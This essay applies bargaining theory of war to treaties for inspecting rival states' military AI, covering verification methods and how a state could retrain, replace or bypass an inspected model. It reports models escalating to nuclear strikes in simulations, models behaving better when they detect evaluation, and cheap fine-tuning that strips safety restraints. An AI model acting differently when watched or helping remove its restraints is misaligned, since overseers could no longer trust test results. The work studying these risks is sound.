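# Why verifying an AI's current dispositions may not solve commitment problems between states

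## Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

Two rival states, A and B, might one day agree by treaty to inspect each other's military AI. Suppose A lets B's engineers examine the AI that plans A's operations and steers its weapons. The engineers run it through thousands of simulated crises, study its inner workings, and become convinced that it would not start an attack on B or help A's officers cheat on the treaty. B's government trusts its engineers but continues to fear A, and some of its ministers want to attack while B still has a good chance of winning.

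Those ministers may be wrong, but they understand the inspection. The engineers established how A's AI behaves now, while the ministers are thinking of a time some years off, when A may be far stronger and may run a different AI. They see nothing in A's present good conduct that would bind it to behave well then. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem and distinguish it from problems that arise when one side hides something. Inspection affects the two kinds of problem very differently.

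### What there is to inspect

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. A computer feeds the model many examples, compares its output with what the developers want, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output comes closer. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. Efforts to improve AI increasingly concentrate on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review.

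A model's disposition is how it would currently behave across a range of situations, including ones it has never encountered. The weights largely determine this disposition, though the instructions and tools that operators give the model also matter. An inspection is any procedure by which one state learns facts about another's AI systems, from behavioural tests to examination of the weights. A state would want an inspection for what *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, calls verifiability, the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying with an agreement. Compliance goes on for years, but a disposition belongs only to the current model, and the state that owns the model can keep training it.

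### The puzzle and the bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. War is destructive, and both sides know this before they start. Whatever settlement the fighting produces, they could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided the losses of war.

States may fight because their leaders are irrational, or because leaders enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought both explanations were important but set them aside to ask whether war could break out even between governments that sensibly weigh all the losses. Most existing explanations did not address this question. The lack of a world government leaves states free to attack each other, but it doesn't explain why a state would choose war despite the losses. Each side may expect to gain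 more from war than it loses, but that doesn't explain the choice either, because a deal might give both sides even more.

The argument needs only a little arithmetic. Let the disputed good, say a stretch of territory, be worth 1 to each side, and let *x* be the share that goes to A, so that B gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and takes everything; otherwise B takes everything. War costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the good. A's expected return from war is then

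*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *c*<sub>A</sub> = *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>

and B's, by the same reasoning, is 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. A prefers any deal that gives it more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is to say any deal in which A's share stays below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer peace whenever

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

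This interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both states prefer to war. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> (unless the limits of 0 and 1 cut it short), so there is always room for a deal as long as *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> is greater than zero.

Suppose the two are evenly matched, with *p* = 0.5, and war would destroy value worth 0.1 to each. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. An even split gives each 0.5, which is 0.1 more than war because nothing is destroyed. The range of such deals moves with *p*. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and an even split would now be worse for A than war.

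The cost terms measure the damage of war relative to the value of the prize, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war between them would be short. The result also rests on three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to half of it for certain, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. The prize must also be divisible.

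### When one side hides something

An information problem is a failure to reach a deal because one side knows something the other does not and has reason to misrepresent it. In the simplest version, the sides disagree about their odds of winning. Suppose war still costs each side 0.1, and A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B believes its own chance is 0.5. A will not settle for less than 0.7, nor B for less than 0.4. These minimums add up to 1.1, which is more than the good's total value of 1.

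Uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight has the same effect, even when both agree on the odds. Suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks the two equally likely. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its costs are high. Demanding 0.9 gives A 0.9 half of the time and a war worth 0.4 to A the other half, for an average of 0.65. That is more than 0.6, so a rational A takes an even chance of a war that it would have avoided had it known B's costs.

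Ignorance alone does not explain this, because B could tell A the truth. But if A softened its demands whenever B said it was ready to fight, B would say so whether or not it were true, and A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that some "blustering in St. Petersburg" was certain to come.

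Fearon's other case is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. His estimate was better grounded because Japan had a superior intelligence service and he knew how far its reformed army had come. Japan offered compromises and Russia refused them. Japan could hardly correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it meant to win might have spoiled the plan. A trusted inspector, had one existed, might have helped.

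### When nothing is hidden

A commitment problem is a failure to reach a deal because at least one side will later have reason to break it, even if neither side is hiding anything now. The absence of a world government matters here because no authority can hold states to a deal the way a court holds parties to a contract, so a deal lasts only while each side finds it worth keeping. Fearon described three situations in which that condition fails.

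In a preventive war, a declining state (one whose chance of winning will shrink) attacks to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The rising state would be willing to promise to stay moderate, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more. In this account, the declining state fights because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peace, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

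Preemptive war comes from an advantage in striking first. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the running example, suppose that whichever state strikes first wins with probability 0.65. A will keep a deal only if it gets at least 0.55, which is 0.65 minus the cost of war. B also wants at least 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Both would still rather split the good evenly than fight a war in which neither strikes first, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Fearon doubted that advantages this large often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of deals both states would accept, which makes it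 easier for the other causes of war to prevent a deal.

The third case is bargaining over territory that gives power to whoever holds it, such as the Golan Heights. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns might have preferred losing the islands to fighting the Soviet Union, but they expected Stalin to use the stronger position to press for more. They refused, and the Winter War followed.

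If a good can't be divided, the only possible outcomes are all or nothing, and both may fall outside the bargaining range. Fearon accepted this logic but found it unconvincing as an explanation of real wars. States can compensate each other with money or with concessions on another matter, and the United States bought both Louisiana and Alaska. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. When such a compromise is out of the question, the reason usually lies in domestic politics. For example, a dispute over the Spanish throne preceded the Franco-Prussian war, and nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns. The political scientist Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that war over an indivisible good is already a lottery. Two evenly matched states could instead toss a coin for the throne. The toss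 would be worth 0.5 to each, whereas fighting would be worth 0.4 after subtracting the losses from war. They don't toss the coin because the loser could still go to war. On Powell's reading, indivisibility is therefore a commitment problem, which leaves only two kinds of rational explanation for war.

### A test for telling the two apart

Powell also suggested a way to tell information problems from commitment problems. He proposed studying the dispute as if both sides had complete information about the present, to see whether they would still fight. If they wouldn't, the states have an information problem, and a good enough inspection would solve it. If they would, inspection would not remove the cause of the conflict.

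Real cases often mix the two. In the 1930s Britain was deeply unsure what Hitler wanted, and it made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Powell points out that Britain moved closer to war as it became less uncertain. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy. In a purely informational account, war would instead have come because Britain was still uncertain and offered a little too little. Proposals for inspecting AI should give some weight to the possibility that better information brings war closer, since they tend to assume that whatever the inspectors find will calm people down.

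In the opening case, B may refuse the treaty even if it knows A's weights, its arsenal and the sincere intentions of its ministers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether full information would be enough to resolve another fear, that the United States might one day use very powerful AI to threaten the survival of its rivals. They argue that if those rivals needed only to learn what Washington wants and can do, the danger of a preventive attack would be purely a problem of information. If Washington would have an incentive to break its word later, someone has to change the incentives or remove the option. They add that one act can address both problems, because a government that publicly signals good intentions also stakes its reputation on them.

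Patell and Guest give two reasons why facts about the present may not reassure a rival state. The first is a power shift, a change over time in each state's chance of winning a war. How a state behaves while others can resist it may reveal little about how it would behave once they cannot. The second is that a state's type can change. In game theory, a player's type is its unobserved characteristics, here whether a state would exploit a rival once it could. Standard models hold type fixed, but in practice officials leave, and those who stay change their aims, perhaps more so as dominance comes within reach. Fearon's argument does not need the second reason. In his model the states "understand each other's motivations perfectly well", those motivations never change, and the bargain can still collapse. A's growing strength can therefore be enough to make B reject a deal, even if B does not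 think A's rulers are wicked or will become so.

How much stronger is a matter of dispute. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no other state could resist or punish it. No treaty signed beforehand would then constrain it. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance at under 10 percent. Fearon is also sceptical. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would need thousands of steps to go right with no chance of a real-world test, and that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle its bombs in. If he is right,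 a nuclear-armed B has less to lose from A's rise than its ministers suppose. But the book's editors observe that fear of a rival nearing such a capability could motivate a preventive attack even if the capability is a fantasy.

### Where the framework is thin

The argument so far treats a state as one rational person. Fearon acknowledged this, and he acknowledged evidence that real leaders are less rational than that. If hidden military strength often mattered in the way his model requires, we would expect governments to lower their estimate of their own chances in a war when a rival stands firm in a crisis. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

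States also contain factions, and Powell shows how this can produce a war that neither country, taken as a whole, would want. Suppose the faction in office in A gets 80 percent of whatever the country holds, but only 20 percent if it loses office. Peace gives it an even chance of staying in office, victory guarantees that it stays, and defeat leaves it nothing. A holds half of the disputed good, and a war at even odds would destroy a tenth of it. For A as a country, war is worth 0.45 and peace 0.5. For the faction, war is worth 0.36 and peace 0.25, and B would rather fight than concede enough to make the faction prefer peace. An inspector who fully understood A's AI and A's national interest could therefore still wrongly predict peace.

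A further complication with AI is that, at least in the United States, companies rather than the government are building the most capable systems. Patell and Guest reply that the government may buy those systems or form closer ties with the companies, and that rivals may assume such ties exist anyway. This probably justifies still speaking of "state A" and its promises, though B would also want to know who in A can keep them.

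## What inspecting a rival's AI can settle

### A war that inspection prevents

Suppose A relies on AI to steer its drones and plan its attacks, and only A knows how well it would perform in battle. War will cost A 0.1, in the same units as before, if the AI performs well and 0.4 if it performs badly. For simplicity, A wins with probability 0.5 either way, and war costs B 0.1. B makes a single offer, and A either takes it or fights.

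This is the earlier example of hidden costs with the two states' places exchanged. B can offer A a share of 0.4, which A accepts in either case, and keep 0.6. Or it can offer 0.1, which brings B 0.9 if A's AI is poor and a war worth 0.4 if it is good. Let *q* be the probability, in B's eyes, that A's AI is poor. The low offer is worth on average

0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.5*q*

to B, which is more than 0.6 whenever *q* is above 0.4. At even odds B therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the result is war.

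B would not change its offer on A's word alone, but it would after an inspection it trusts. B's engineers find out how the AI performs, B offers 0.4 or 0.1 depending on the result, and A accepts. The risk of war falls from one half to zero. B's average return rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The gain of 0.1 equals the expected loss from war, since a war that destroys 0.2 would have happened half of the time.

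All of that gain goes to B. A ends up with 0.4 if its AI is good and 0.1 if it is poor, with or without the inspection, so B may have to offer A a larger share in return for access. If B promised 0.45 to an A whose AI proved good, B would keep 0.55, still much better than the 0.4 it gets from war. An A with poor AI would prefer that B not find out, but once an A with good AI has a reason to let the engineers in, a refusal suggests that A's AI is poor. B could still be wrong, since an A with good AI might also refuse in order to protect its secrets.

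Inspection can reduce the risk of war even if the engineers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose their report is right 80 percent of the time, whether the AI is good or poor. Starting from even odds, a report that the AI is poor raises *q* to 0.8, and a report that it is good lowers *q* to 0.2, which is low enough for B to make the generous offer. War then happens only when the AI is good and the engineers call it poor, which is one case in ten. If the report were right only 55 percent of the time, a report that the AI is good would lower *q* only to 0.45, so B would make the low offer whatever the engineers reported, and the risk of war would stay at one half.

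A fallible inspection can also start a war. Suppose B initially thought there was only a 30 percent chance that A's AI was poor. Without an inspection, B would have made the generous offer and kept the peace. If its engineers are right 80 percent of the time and report that the AI is poor, *q* rises to about 0.63 and B switches to the low offer. If that report is wrong, A fights. The overall chance of this is 14 percent, which B accepts because its average return still rises slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.64. So whether inspection makes peace more likely depends on how accurate it is and on what B believed beforehand.

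States may well misjudge each other's AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems, but several of his points hold equally well for two states. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly as developers add data and computing power, and a war fought with new kinds of weapons has no precedent from which to estimate the odds. If he is right, A and B have more to learn from inspection than Russia and Japan did.

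### Behaviour, intentions and later conduct

B's engineers can at least try to measure how A's AI would perform in battle, because that is part of the AI's disposition. But B's ministers want to know whether A's government is planning an attack now, and whether it will attack or break the treaty some years from now. Examining the AI gives only indirect evidence about either question.

Inspecting a rival's AI does give some evidence about its leaders' intentions, because governments decide what their military AI is for. If inspectors found that A had trained its AI to disable B's missiles without warning, B would have learned something alarming about A's leaders. A model's history can be as informative as its behaviour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that is easy to misuse. Its safeguards may have been too weak from the start,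 or someone may have removed them through further training, and an inspector who only watches the model's behaviour may be unable to tell which.

A clean result is harder to interpret. A government that is planning an attack can keep its dangerous systems away from the inspectors, or attack with weapons that need no AI. Its AI may also obey whatever orders its officers give. Such an AI would have the same disposition under a peaceful government as under an aggressive one, so B would learn almost nothing about the people giving the orders even if it understood the AI perfectly.

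Some invented numbers show how far a clean result might move B. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A is planning an attack and that it isn't. A peaceful government would pass the inspection 90 percent of the time, and one planning an attack would pass 60 percent of the time, for the reasons just given. If A passes, the probability that it is planning an attack falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

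B's engineers may have made no mistake at all about the AI they examined, and B's estimate has moved by ten points.

Evidence about A's later conduct is even weaker, because it depends on what can be inferred about A's present intentions. A government that means well today can change its mind, lose office or retrain its AI after the engineers leave. A government with bad intentions may hide them and wait. Patell and Guest argue that the gains from a decisive strategic advantage could be so large that an aggressive state would willingly accept the disadvantages of appearing restrained until it had one.

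Indirect evidence can still be enough to keep the peace. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether the United States could gain such an advantage or would use it to destroy other states, so the United States may only need to reassure its rival somewhat. In the example, if B would attack only when it thought an attack by A was more than 45 percent likely, the fall from 50 to 40 percent would be enough to stop it from attacking. B's ministers would still have no answer about the years ahead, but they might accept that for now.

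### What inspectors can find out today

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into verifying two claims. The first is that all of a state's declared uses of AI comply with the rules. To confirm this, B must check that the models A presents are the ones A trained and runs, and then that those models have the required properties. The second claim is that there are no undeclared uses. To confirm this, B must account for all the work done in the data centres it knows of and establish that A has no hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so the inspection is roughly as strong as its weakest part, and even flawless tests of the declared models won't help if A keeps another model elsewhere.

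The obvious way to check a model's properties is to put it in many situations and watch what it does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment of this sort by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five language models (AI models that read and write text) played the military and diplomatic decision-makers of simulated countries. The models could choose actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but all five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most of them chose violent or even nuclear escalation in rare cases.

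Those models are old now, but tests of any model can miss rare behaviour. If A's AI would launch an attack in 3 out of every 1,000 crises, B's engineers could run 1,000 simulated crises and still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attack. More runs would help if the simulations resemble real crises. Nobody can be sure they do, because no two countries with AI of this kind have fought a war.

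A model may also behave differently because it has noticed the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated and behaved better as a result. B can reduce random error by running more tests, but if A's AI can tell a simulation from a real crisis, even a million simulations may show only how it behaves in simulations. A's officials could also interfere with the tests. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest operator might identify test questions by their wording or by the network address they come from, and supply false answers, though this may be difficult.

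B's engineers might try to get round the problem by looking inside the model. Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a model's internal workings correspond to ideas people can understand, such as an intention to deceive. Fujimoto and Benz judge that this research has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. They contrast this with a 1987 treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile but permitted another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, and experts on either side could check the measurement against an objective standard. There is no equivalent measurement of whether A's AI is harmless.

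Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says that developers generally let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but not examine its weights, training data or algorithms. Developers want to protect their secrets, and a military would have much stronger reasons to do so. Inspectors would also need to keep their exact tests secret, because if A knew them in advance, it could train its AI to pass them without changing how the AI behaves elsewhere.

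Part of the answer may be to have a computer program do the inspecting. Both sides read the program in advance, it runs on A's private data, and B receives the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each party's data stayed hidden from the others. He thinks the method is ready for use with commercial models. But it relies on security features in ordinary AI chips, which he would not count on to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

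For state secrets he proposes a stronger method. While A's AI is running, A's computers would produce a kind of digital fingerprint of the model and data in use, which identifies them without revealing their contents. Later A would bring the model and data to a secure data centre that A and B oversee together. Computers there would confirm that both match the fingerprints, run B's tests and release only the results. A could then no longer run one model on the machines that produced the fingerprints and show the inspectors another. The centre has not been built yet, and it would not make the tests better at predicting behaviour.

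Hidden systems require different methods. Baker and colleagues list technical methods, such as security features inside chips, devices that tap data passing between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. They also list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and espionage. They expect that states could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The other methods could start sooner, but a whistleblower programme works only if someone who knows about the violation is willing to talk, so it might miss a secret project with a small, loyal staff.

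Their methods are also aimed at detecting large projects, such as training a leading model, which takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Running a finished copy may take far less, and Baker and colleagues think that only the chip features and the data taps might detect it. They add that small AI systems may often be good enough for narrow military purposes. B might therefore be able to rule out a secret rival to the world's best models and still miss a small model that guides missiles.

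*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, reaches a similar conclusion. For rules on what states may compute in their data centres, it finds that states could not verify compliance today but could after about five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it rates the prospects as very limited today and still limited after those five years, because weapons move around and armies keep them secret. These estimates assume difficult conditions, in which algorithms improve quickly and states can train large models across many small sites. Even so, inspecting the AI that steers A's weapons, as B's engineers did at the start, is close to the hardest case for verification.

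Inspection can be worth having even if it is imperfect. When US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the missile treaty in 1988, he conceded that absolute verification does not exist but argued that several layers of procedures were enough. The earlier arithmetic partly supports his argument, since engineers who were right 80 percent of the time removed most of the risk of war when B began at even odds. No one knows how often today's tests would be right about a rival's military AI.

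### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but have announced nothing like the inspection that A and B agreed to. They held a first round of talks shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the end of the visit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

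The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a fuller account of the plans in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This could matter because B will believe a test result more readily if its own experts accept the test, and two governments that had already compared methods would have less to argue about if they ever allowed inspections. But exchanging methods wouldn't in itself give either country access to the other's models.

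Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

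Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise about human control, and examining the AI would be a poor way to do it. Whether an officer must approve an attack depends mostly on military orders and the software around the model, so two armies could use identical weights while only one kept the promise. The governments would also have to settle what counts as a human taking part, or an inspector would not know what to look for. One question, raised by Centrum.cz, is whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

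Suppose scientists and diplomats solve all these problems. B's engineers can examine every AI system A has and learn exactly how each would behave in any situation, without A losing any secrets. B also knows for certain what A's ministers intend today. The rest of the argument assumes all of this, but B's ministers must still decide whether to attack while they have a good chance of winning.

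## How a state can change its AI after the inspection

Suppose B's engineers finish inspecting A's AI on 1 March and correctly conclude that it would refuse to start an attack on B. Their finding applies only to the weights, instructions and tools the AI had that day. If A changes any of these on 2 March, the finding is still true of the old system, but B no longer knows how the AI that A is using would behave.

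A can change its AI after the inspection because it owns the system. Its engineers hold the weights, its officers write the instructions, and its government chooses which jobs to give the AI. B could rely on the AI's firm aversion to aggression to restrain a later government that wanted war only if that government had no way around the AI. It would have at least five: A could retrain the model, replace it, override it, use it to build a successor without its restraints, or fight with weapons and methods the model invented.

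A has a strong reason to remove a restraint on its AI when that restraint keeps A from something it wants, and little reason otherwise. The March finding is therefore most likely to be out of date just when B needs it.

### Retraining the model

Suppose that in June a new defence minister decides A's AI is too cautious. Engineers train it further, with striking first marked as the right answer. The new version plans operations as well as the old one but no longer has the reluctance that B's engineers found.

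The best evidence on how easily an owner can do this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can alter them. Patell and Guest cite work from 2023 and 2024, by Lermen and colleagues and by Arditi and colleagues, as evidence that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo a model's usual training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, so these results might no longer hold.

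Attempts to remove a model's restraints mostly succeed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to strip the restraints from 21 open-weight models, five of which had protection designed to prevent this. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. An attempt counted only if the model also kept at least 90 percent of its previous score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities poses little threat. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose restraints were already fairly weak, went from 0.64 to 0.90.

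Most of those models were small, but in a first trial with larger ones, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after further training on just 64 examples. A version about a ninth of its size had reached 0.83, so being larger gave no protection, at least in this range. The defences gave little protection. One brought the worst score down by 0.12, but the protected model had lost more than half of its score on the general test before anyone attacked it. Others worked against a deliberately weakened attack but failed against the full one. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights), while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

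A newer approach is to keep certain knowledge out of a model from the start, instead of training the finished model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Sorting the texts took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the models' unrelated abilities did not get worse. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had.

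This should reassure B only a little. A reluctance to attack is a propensity, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, which a model can pick up from almost any text. For example, models trained on data without toxic material did not consistently resist later tampering any better than others. A filtered model could also use the missing knowledge once someone supplied it along with a question. And 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training, since anyone equipped to run the first hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers thought that good training material might be harder to get, because one research collection on the subject, with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would stop some private groups, but it would hardly stop a defence ministry, which might also have kept the texts it filtered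 out.

All these experiments model an outsider with a small budget. A has its original training data, its own engineers and its own data centres, so it should find its AI easier to change. However, the tests measured whether models refuse individual requests, and a military system's reluctance to start a war may be harder to remove. Even so, B would be relying on a kind of durability that researchers have so far failed to produce in much simpler cases.

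To detect retraining, B would need to check that the weights in use are still the ones its engineers examined. The digital fingerprints that Harack proposes could show that the weights had changed, but A will want to update its AI for ordinary reasons, so a change would not prove bad faith. Even a well-intentioned update might do harm, because Hossain and colleagues found that further training on innocent material also weakened restraints somewhat. B would therefore have to inspect every new version.

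### Replacing it with another model

A could leave the inspected model untouched and give its job to a different one. It might do so openly, announcing in July that a better model will take over, in which case B needs to inspect the new model before it enters service. Or A might keep the old model running in the building that B's engineers visited while a second model, which they have never seen, plans the attack somewhere else. B would then have to find the computers that run the second model.

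AI companies release new models several times a year, so a state that wants a current model will have to replace it often, even if the state doesn't intend to cheat. Switching a whole military to another model takes longer. The US Defense Department made such a switch in 2026, after a quarrel with the company that supplied its model.

The department had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 26 February Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180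 days.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on its AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Eleven days later, Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) described a hurried migration of classified work away from Anthropic and the first uses of leading models tuned for the military. About eight months after the dispute came to a head, the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

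That was later than planned. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, citing the BBC, reported that officials had used Claude until the week before the announcement, and that it had supported operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the department's main system for sorting intelligence, and Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said this made it hard to remove. A rival watching for a sudden switch would have seen the old model still in use for months while its replacements were already running alongside it.

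The courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that declaring Anthropic a risk under one law was retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the department's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works" (quoted in Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. The evidence before it included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge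 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the appeals court accepted that the department had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would no longer do work the department considered authorised. The department could see how Claude behaved at the time, but worried about how Anthropic might change it later. B's ministers would recognise that fear, whether or not it was justified.

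The dispute was about a supplier's terms and involved no treaty. The department argued that the law, not a company, should determine how it uses what it buys, and a government can hold that view and still keep its promises to other states. The case does show B that Anthropic's limits lasted only as long as the department was willing to accept them, and that the department needed about eight months to do without Anthropic. B could also have followed the dispute in the newspapers, because Anthropic was a separate company that could refuse in public and go to court. If A's AI came from a government laboratory, B might not hear about a similar dispute at all.

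### New instructions, or people instead

A can also misuse its AI without changing the inspected weights, by feeding it false information. Suppose the AI will plan strikes on B only in self-defence. A's officers could give it fake radar data showing B's missiles already in the air. The AI would then plan what it takes to be a counterattack, and A would use the plan to launch a surprise attack. B's engineers may have described the AI's disposition correctly, but that disposition does little to protect B if A controls the information the AI responds to.

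A state can also change how its AI behaves through more ordinary instructions. Developers usually give a model a set of directions, called a system prompt, that it reads before every task. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) suggest that two states could publish these directions, but note that each would then have to verify that the other's systems actually used them and kept using them. They also describe a loophole in any agreement that covers only some of a state's AI. If the treaty binds only the defence ministry's systems, A can send a forbidden task to another department's systems.

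If no AI will plan the war, A's staff officers can plan it themselves, as officers did before language models existed. The AI could continue to handle fuel and spare parts, tasks it would not refuse. To detect this, B would have to monitor the orders A's officers receive and the information the AI receives while A is using it, because inspecting the weights would reveal neither.

If A's forces depend so heavily on the AI that staff officers could not run a modern campaign by themselves, the AI's refusal would be a real obstacle for a while. The American case suggests this, since the department kept using Claude past its own deadline. How long the obstacle lasted would depend on how soon A could retrain the model or find another, so A's dependence on its AI could delay an attack without ruling it out.

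### A successor without the restraints

AI systems already help developers build the next generation of AI. Suppose A's inspected model would refuse any request to plan an attack on B. A's engineers instead ask it to write training software and check thousands of practice logistics problems for a new model that will be better at running supply lines. The engineers decide what the new model learns about the use of force, and they leave out the inspected model's restraint. The inspected model has behaved as B's engineers predicted, but it has helped produce a more capable model that would attack B.

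For Patell and Guest this is one of the main difficulties with any guarantee about an AI's behaviour, because a guarantee about one system need not cover the systems it helps to make. They consider a restraint that each model would insist on passing to the next, but expect it to be extremely hard to build. Even a small chance of failure adds up. If a restraint had a 95 percent chance of surviving each handover, the chance that it would survive ten would be

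0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.6.

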